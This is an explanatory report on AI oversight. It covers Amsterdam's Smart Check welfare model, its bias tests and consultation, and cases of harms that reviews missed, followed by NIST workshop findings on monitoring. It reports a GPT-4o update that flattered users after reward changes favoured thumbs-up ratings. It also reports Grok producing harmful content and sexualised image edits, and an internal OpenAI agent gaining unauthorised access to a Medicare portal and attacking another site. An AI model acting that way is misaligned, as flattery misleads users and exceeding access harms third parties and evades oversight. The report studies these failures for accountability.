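Faster drafting also gives people more to approve. Masoero did not measure how long reviewers spent on the drafts, and left open whether the system saved any effort overall. If each of the 92 corrections took ten minutes to check properly, a reviewer would need more than 15 hours, and she would be tempted to skim a single large batch. Any mistake she missed would reach every customer and AI agent that relied on the page.

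An organisation could make its documents easier to trust by recording, next to each important statement, when it was last verified and whether this was done by reading it from the system, testing it, or asking the person responsible. The hospital would then see that software had confirmed the scribe's model version that morning, but that only a manager's statement from two years ago supported the claim about clinicians.

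The benefits office could also measure accuracy directly, which almost none of these audits attempted. Suppose it picked 60 statements at random from its compliance files and spent half an hour checking each one by examining the system, reading its logs or asking the staff who use it. If six proved false after 30 hours of work, the office could estimate that about 10% of the statements in its files were wrong, regardless of when they were last updated, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%.

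## Studies of consultation with affected people

Even accurate, up-to-date documentation can omit a harm that nobody in the organisation thought of. One reason to consult the people a system affects is that they may already know about the harm. Most research on consultation consists of interviews and surveys about how organisations do it. A welfare project in Amsterdam is a rare case where what affected people said about a system can be compared with how it later performed.

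### How organisations consult people

A citizens' panel brings residents together to make recommendations. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes panels that work in groups of about 12 and also meet as a whole. Workshops are shorter and less formal. Amsterdam held ten design dialogues with residents and others when it wrote its general plan for AI. Public comment lets anyone respond in writing to a proposal. A survey, such as the city's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, can reach more people but mostly limits them to questions the organisation chose.

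Advisory boards and user councils last longer than a single project. A user council represents people who depend on a service, such as welfare recipients, while an advisory board may include none of them. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, began in 2022 as a group of academic experts.

An organisation can consult people when it chooses a system's purpose, while it designs the system, when it has a prototype, or after launch. Earlier consultation leaves more room to change the system, but it takes place when people know less about how the system will behave.

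Participants' power also varies. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) placed methods used in AI on this ladder, with surveys and public comment at the bottom, workshops and user testing in the middle, and citizens' juries near the top. But participants' power also depends on whether the organisation needs their consent. A company can ignore a citizens' jury as easily as a survey, whereas the hospital that set up its own language model needed its works council's agreement.

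### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been making this selection. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and to find real problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

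The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model was trained on 3,400 past welfare investigations. A later version scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

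In autumn 2021, about two years into the work, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a welfare advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council called on the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam lists three objections. The model used variables such as year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory. It processed a lot of personal data to find few irregularities (the council put fraud at about 3% of applications). The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

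The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had approved it. The Participation Council had no power to block the project and took no further part.

Two months later, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

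Whether such a model is fair depends on which errors the city counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

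Three of the four measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The other, the third measure, shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often mistaken. No adjustment could equalise all four measures while the groups differed in how many applications needed investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread unjustified investigations evenly.

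To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases that had merited investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases. On the earlier applications, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

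Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found a broadly similar problem with parents. Full-time parents who needed no investigation were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and the correction for nationality widened the gap. The city had not checked for this gap.

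### The live pilot

The city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot. Accounts differ on the exact months, but in all of them the pilot fell between spring and the end of summer. City councillors learned of the project only in March of that year.

This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both differences had run in the opposite direction in the first test. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

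The training sample is a fairly clear cause of some of the extra investigations. More than half of its cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample will tend to flag too many applicants, and the city could have raised the score needed for a flag to offset this. The reversal is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, the correction may have worked only on the older applications, or investigators may have judged borderline cases differently.

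Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But a gap at least this large would appear almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The real counts may give a clearer answer, but a pilot of this size could hardly prove that the model did not discriminate, which was the assurance the city wanted.

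The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in either version. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center instead reports that an employee reviewed each application alongside the model.

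In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

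The *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but omits the results of the pilot. It still contains the claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff.

### What the council saw and what the tests found

The Participation Council objected before the city had any test results, and it was right that discrimination was a serious risk. Its most useful contribution was to question whether a small amount of fraud justified scoring every applicant. No bias test could answer that question, and the objection would have applied even if wrongful investigations had been distributed perfectly evenly.

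Advocates also knew things about welfare that the data did not include. They wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would hide behind the technology and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

The tests showed whom the errors affected, which the council could not have known. In its published objections, the council did not predict that the first version would wrongly flag more men, or that a later one would wrongly flag more women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory, but only the city's test revealed the pattern of the caseworkers' errors.

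The council and the tests could have complemented each other better. Members might have suggested comparing parents with other applicants, especially since van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare. But the council left the project before the city corrected the model, so it never advised on the version that went live. Open Research Amsterdam says participation played a crucial role in the project. Participation did change the model's variables, but the city did not act on the council's main advice for twenty months, until the pilot produced figures that were politically difficult to defend.

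### How companies and researchers involve people

Amsterdam consulted more thoroughly than most AI developers seem to. Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people in late 2022 and early 2023, nine of whom worked in commercial AI laboratories. The method interviewees mentioned most often was asking outsiders, usually experts rather than members of the public, for feedback on a product. Many could name methods but had little experience of using them.

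They gave several reasons. Participation takes time and money, often no particular team is responsible for it, and companies see little to gain from publishing the results. It is also hard to decide whom to ask about a general-purpose model that could affect almost anyone. One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no decision-making power. Their sample was small and favoured people interested in participation, so ordinary practice at the time may have been weaker still.

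Academic projects have a similar limitation. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and Yang (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that the approaches called participation vary so much that it is difficult to tell how much influence any of them gives people. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) summarises a review of 80 research articles, which found that most projects involved people without letting them influence the core objectives.

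In Kallina and colleagues' survey of 130 AI practitioners, typical users took part in 58% of the projects. Only 11% of practitioners involved non-users affected by their system, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

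Most outside participants tested prototypes or ease of use after the company had decided what the system was for. In ten follow-up interviews, nearly everyone said that management or a customer had set the objective. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers cared only about the possible damage to the company's reputation.

These are practitioners' own reports, and most respondents were men based in the UK. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. It accepted only people who had taken part in AI work within the previous two years, so it excluded anyone developers had never asked to take part.

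### Advice that organisations can ignore

Canada's federal government includes consultation in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that departments complete before they use an automated system to make or support decisions. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the assessment, counts consultation as a measure that reduces risk. If a department scores at least 80% of the available points for such measures, the tool cuts the system's risk score by 15%, and a lower score can mean fewer safeguards. Consultation can therefore help a department qualify for lighter requirements even if the people it consulted opposed the system, so the form is better evidence that a department consulted people than that it acted on what they said.

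Companies can also act against the advice of their ethics boards. Axon, a US company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project.

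The board had the same formal powers in both cases, but it influenced one decision and failed to prevent the other announcement. Publicity achieved what the board's vote had not. But a resignation works only once, and only for people whose departure will attract attention. Cases like this also make the news because they end badly, so they cannot show how often companies follow their boards' advice.

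### Three explanations for missed harms

Organisations that consult people and still miss harms may have asked the wrong people. Kallina and colleagues' survey supports this explanation for companies, which mostly hear from users and customers. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, would learn what recruiters think of it but not what happened to the applicants they rejected. This explanation accounts for much less in Amsterdam, where the council included welfare recipients and their advocates.

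Another possibility is that organisations consult people too early, before anyone can observe how the system behaves. In Amsterdam, the council gave its advice before the first bias test, the correction and the pilot. The company practitioners, however, say they usually consult people too late, once there is a prototype and the purpose is fixed. In both cases people get only one opportunity to comment, so they cannot judge later versions if it comes early or question the purpose if it comes late.

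Evidence from all of these settings supports the third explanation, that nobody is required to respond to the advice. Amsterdam changed its variables but continued the experiment that the council wanted to end. Groves and colleagues' interviewee was sent back for different answers, and Axon announced a product much like the one its board had opposed. Choosing participants better would not have been enough in any of these cases.

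A city can have a duty to answer objections without having to act on them. The Participation Council wanted the project stopped, which would have left the caseworkers' bias in place and probably unmeasured. If the city had been required to answer each objection in writing before the pilot, it would have had to explain why the expected benefit justified using everyone's data and what result would make it stop. Councillors could then have debated those reasons before the model scored any real applicants. However, a written reply can be empty unless someone with authority over the project reads it.

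### Early advice and continuing complaints

The strongest reason to consult people early is that a plan is easier to change than a finished system. In 2019 Amsterdam could have dropped Smart Check, or chosen another purpose, and lost little more than the time spent in some meetings. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. By 2023 the city had years of work to defend, and the staff who had done it wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Kallina and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to report how affected people helped set a system's objective.

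Early consultation cannot show what a later update will do. Complaints and appeals can serve as continuing consultation, because people can report unanticipated harms whenever they occur. Of the 29 organisations whose guidance Kallina and colleagues reviewed, 15 recommended involving people in scrutiny or monitoring. Complaints can also reveal problems that predate the AI. A year before the Participation Council heard of Smart Check, Amsterdam councillors were already asking how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications and dealt with complaints of discrimination (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

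People can complain only if they know they have been wronged. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged might be investigated and then receive her benefit, so she would have no refusal to appeal. She also could not tell from her own case that the model flagged women more often. People who are ill, short of time or afraid of the welfare office may not complain. In New York, most test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

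The number of complaints is also a poor measure of change. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people a month and ten of them complain. If an unannounced update raises the number of wrong refusals to 150, the office should expect 15 complaints. Random variation would produce 15 or more in about one month out of twelve even without the update. The office would learn more by checking whether the complaints share a cause, and by recording which version of the system handled each case and which group the applicant belonged to.

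A standing user council could help interpret those complaints and advise on each major change, if it lasts. Amsterdam withdrew the regulation on its Participation Council in February 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). In the meantime, the city planned to consult organisations representing the same people. A later decision, the *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on a new advisory council for welfare clients or their representatives.

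Very little research could show whether any of these arrangements reduces harm. The surveys and interviews record what people in AI projects remember doing, not what happened to those affected. Only the Amsterdam investigation follows a system into live use after consultation, and it covers one version for a few months. The journalists could do this because the city ran their tests on its own records and gave them totals for each group, which kept applicants' data private. Researchers could use the same method for longer, but they would need to list people's objections before launch, compare them with errors and complaints after each update, and do the same for similar systems whose developers had consulted nobody.

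## Case reports of harms that reviews missed

Some case reports show what a system's reviewers knew when they approved it, because a company or government later explained who noticed what, and when. Complaints and test results show that a system went wrong, but they rarely include this information.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, went wrong in May 2025 after someone changed its instructions. It went wrong again that winter, when users began using it to digitally undress people in photographs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website, and the government learned of it almost twelve weeks later.

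| Step | GPT-4o update | Grok's instructions | Grok's image editing | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Several training changes at once | New instructions on 14 May 2025 | New button just before Christmas 2025 | No product change; an internal agent received a research task |
| Approval | OpenAI launched it despite some testers' doubts | Skipped, according to xAI | X's yearly risk reports left Grok out | No launch to approve |
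| First harm | From 24 April 2025, exact date unknown | 14 May | Within days | 19 June 2026 |
| Detection | By 27 April | Same day, by users | Within days, by users | By 12 August |
| Correction | 27 to 29 April | Within about a day | January 2026 | Under way by 14 September |
| Disclosure | Same week, in full on 2 May | 15 May | The images were already public | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |

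### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of any of these cases. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering people or agreeing with them. Besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

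Staff had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to resign and start a business. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight popularity gets:

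| Weight of popularity | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before the update | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 30%, after either of two changes | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 40%, after both | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer does. Unlike in cases where a combination of changes goes untested, OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but its tests didn't measure sycophancy. The explanation that the changes combined to cause the problem is provisional, because OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed them one at a time.

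The combined model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on stored tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation with experienced staff | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no warning |
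| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's A/B tests compared users' reactions to the old and new versions, partly by counting thumbs-up ratings. The update had just trained the model to earn those ratings, so it would probably score well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering. The safety evaluations were mostly designed for users who wanted to do harm, so they could miss sycophancy, which harms people who only want advice.

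OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a release test. OpenAI had not explicitly told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI then launched an update that had good results but made some testers uneasy, and later called this "the wrong call". Whether it was a bad decision at the time depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers have doubts about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt six faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so one in four of the updates they doubted would be faulty. That may be too low to justify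 cancelling a launch, but it is high enough to justify another week of testing aimed at whatever bothered the testers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT responded with affirmations that celebrated hunger.

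That user was pretending, so the example shows what the model would have told someone who was ill, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the update hurt. Someone who quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative after a conversation that weekend might never have connected the decision to the update.

Most users also had little reason to suspect an update. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement and included little detail in its release notes. OpenAI was wrong to judge the change minor, which illustrates the weakness of legal thresholds such as "substantial modification": even a developer can misjudge a change to its own product.

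### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

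At least one of these promises led to published results. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model did almost three times better than the latest GPT-4o. The company's later practice of replaying past conversations with a new model could also reveal a change in tone that standard test questions miss. The promise to act on testers' unease is much harder to check, because an outsider would need to know what doubts testers raised about each release and how managers responded.

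Later reporting and litigation concern more than this one update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the April episode in response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people who spiralled after conversations with a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The son had been using GPT-4o, but he died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed. If the parents are right, restoring an earlier version did not remove all of the danger.

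### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and circumvented the company's review process. In February, xAI had also blamed an employee who, without asking, had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

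In Loring and Baptista's terms, review was a stated control at xAI but not an operating one, because a person could change the live instructions without it. Software that blocks any change until a second person approves it would have helped, but a better test would not, since nobody would have run it. After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish them, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

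Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI attributed them to an update to the surrounding code that had been live for 16 hours. This time, it did not claim that anyone had evaded review. Stricter permissions cannot stop a faulty change that reviewers approve or one that the review does not cover.

The explanation for the May incident also comes only from xAI. "Unauthorised" could mean that a rogue employee made the change, or that a manager approved it informally and later disowned it. Outsiders cannot tell which without the company's records, and the rogue employee account is more convenient for the company.

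### Grok's image editing

Grok's image-editing button appeared on X just before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, citing AFP. Users could alter any picture on X, and some removed people's clothes without their consent. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those depicted. In January 2026, X limited the tool to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

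*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, so "at least" overstates its precision. Even half that number would be an enormous harm for a feature that was a few weeks old.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to determine whether X had assessed Grok's risks before deploying it, as the Act requires for critical functions. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk. When she wrote on 3 December 2026, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had breached the Act.

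The dispute is partly about which products a report must cover. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants belongs in the assessment because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If X could leave out a chatbot that works inside its own posts, a platform could avoid assessing a risky function by assigning it to a sister company. Her full study has not been published yet, and the Commission may reach a different view of which products must be covered.

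Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies already rated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports, so X can hardly claim that the industry was unaware of the risks. By 2026, companies were considering generative AI across all kinds of harm.

An assessment might not have prevented the harm. X did cover child sexual abuse material in its reports, and in one it called the spread of this material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. According to Vergnolle, X treated the protection of minors in these reports mainly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. That approach does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph is on it. If X had applied the same reasoning to the new button, it might have written the missing assessment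 and launched the button anyway.

A practical test would have been more useful than a longer report. Testers could have given Grok photographs of adult volunteers and asked it to undress them. If it complied with half of such requests, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Rarity is therefore little excuse for missing this harm, since Grok often complied when asked.

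Vergnolle cites a report that xAI's safety team for Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company had removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. If she is right, better review procedures would have changed little without managers willing to stop a launch.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare files

The model in the Australian case never reached launch review because it was not a product. OpenAI was testing it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal held no private data about individuals.

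In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor". The delay is the more serious part of the case, since it would have been just as long if the agent had reached something sensitive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released. In Australian time, the stages were:

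| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From then until the public knew | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The government therefore received notice 83 days after the access. The more common figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

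Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach during its first stage. OpenAI found it only because its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July, which led the company to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. The relevant record had existed since June, but apparently nobody had examined it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

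The second stage was OpenAI's choice. The company told ITPro and others that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

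The agency did not need a complete account of the breach to protect itself. By 14 September, three days after its staff first read OpenAI's email, they were already tightening the portal's security. They could have started a month earlier if OpenAI had sent a short warning in August. There is still a reason to wait before giving a full account, because early accounts are often wrong. When the government announced the breach, Marles described the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", plural.

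The agency lost time as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so about 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, the same day. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency that received the tip first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A company should report a serious incident by telephone, but the recipient also needs a procedure for recognising serious reports.

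Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not released the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows that the recommendation on mandatory reporting with deadlines asks the government only to "consider" it, though headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) present it as settled. The government plans to introduce an AI law in parliament in 2027, with a regulator that can impose heavy penalties, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

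A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of documenting the incident, Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. The 54 days before OpenAI documented it would have stayed the same, and a company that never examined its records would have had nothing to report. The law would also need to define when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company has confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have argued that most of August did not count.

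### The causes compared

Each of the four causes needs its own remedy:

| Cause | Clearest case | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test for the harm | Grok's image editing, GPT-4o | Test for named harms before launch | Harms that nobody has named |
| A warning overruled | GPT-4o | Decide beforehand what testers' doubts will trigger | Delays to sound updates |
| Review bypassed | Grok's instructions | Make the software require a second person's approval | Faulty changes that reviewers approve |
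| Nobody watching | Medicare files | Monitor agents as they run, and require prompt notice | Incidents that the monitor misses |

Some of these remedies can conflict. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, and a strict approval process might have delayed that repair until Monday. To avoid such delays, an organisation can create an emergency route that lets two people make a change immediately but requires others to review it the next day. Without that later review, people could use the emergency route to bypass review with official permission.

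The causes also overlap. OpenAI's testers warned about GPT-4o, but their warning was vague because nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. If a test result had supported it, the warning might have outweighed the favourable user trials. The missing test and the overruled warning were therefore largely the same failure, and adding the test would probably have been the easier fix.

Detection depended mainly on who could see the harm. Users noticed the flattery and the altered photographs within days, and Grok's odd replies within hours, because they could see the output. Nobody outside OpenAI could see what its agent had done, and detection took seven or eight weeks. Many systems in ordinary workplaces resemble the Australian case in this respect, so their organisations cannot rely on complaints like those that exposed GPT-4o.

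These cases do not show how often review fails, because they are known only because something went wrong and attracted attention. Faults that testers catch before launch seldom become public. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because companies disclose different amounts. OpenAI described its launch process in detail, so readers can find several mistakes in it, while xAI's short statements leave much less to criticise.

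Developers could supply the missing figures by keeping a record of every update, including those they held back. The record would list testers' doubts, the decision, and any serious fault that emerged within, say, three months. Suppose testers had doubts about 20 of 50 launched updates, and five of those 20 proved faulty, compared with one of the other 30. Testers' doubts would then deserve far more weight than OpenAI gave them in April 2025. If faults were equally common in both groups, the company would have better grounds for trusting its user trials.

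## What practitioners say causes the gaps

People who run or study AI systems can explain things that logs and filings don't record, such as why nobody tested a new version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected many such accounts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers about monitoring and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies.

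### How NIST sorted the accounts

The first two workshops, with 33 federal employees and 26 outside experts, were listening sessions built around six questions, one of them about critical barriers to monitoring. In the third, 157 people in moderated groups proposed their own categories of monitoring before they saw NIST's. Staff took notes but did not record the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim.

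Two reviewers then coded the notes, labelling each statement and looking for themes. One label gave the kind of monitoring, such as checking whether a system still works as intended or complies with the rules. Another marked the statement as a gap (a neglected area), a barrier (a known obstacle) or an open question. The reviewers used the same labels for excerpts from the papers.

This method shows which barriers practitioners recognise, but not how common those barriers are. The organisers asked for barriers, so participants were bound to name some. Rao and colleagues count statements by kind of monitoring but not by barrier, so a barrier that one person raised can look as important as one that everybody raised.

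In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though participants could choose more than one role. The quotations are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a complaint about slow procedure came from a company trying to launch a product or a researcher trying to study one. The papers add some independent support, but participants suggested some of them, and many of the quoted passages are arguments or predictions rather than measurements.

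### Speed and workload

Participants found it hard to keep up with vendors' releases. Before a new feature went live, they wanted to confirm that they could monitor it and that it fitted their policies. One asked how to keep technical and policy documents in step with a changing system. That question alone is weak evidence that documents fall behind. Paul and Nandy's financial chatbot is stronger evidence, because its documentation stayed the same while its answers got worse.

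Participants also worried about human monitoring. They said that keeping a person in the loop raises costs, and asked how human checks should fit with AI systems that judge other systems' output. Rao and colleagues also cite Yampolskiy's warning that live systems may be too fast and complex for people to follow. This prediction fits what happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew.

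Some participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They wanted "deviation thresholds", agreed amounts of decline that would trigger a review or a repair. A hospital that never measured its AI scribe's error rate at launch cannot set such a threshold. The hospital also needs correct answers to check the scribe's notes against, and participants said that good reference data were often missing.

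Practitioners also had trouble hiring qualified people and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. A shortage of experts would affect what the organisation measures as well as how much, because someone has to know how a system is likely to fail before they can look for the failure.

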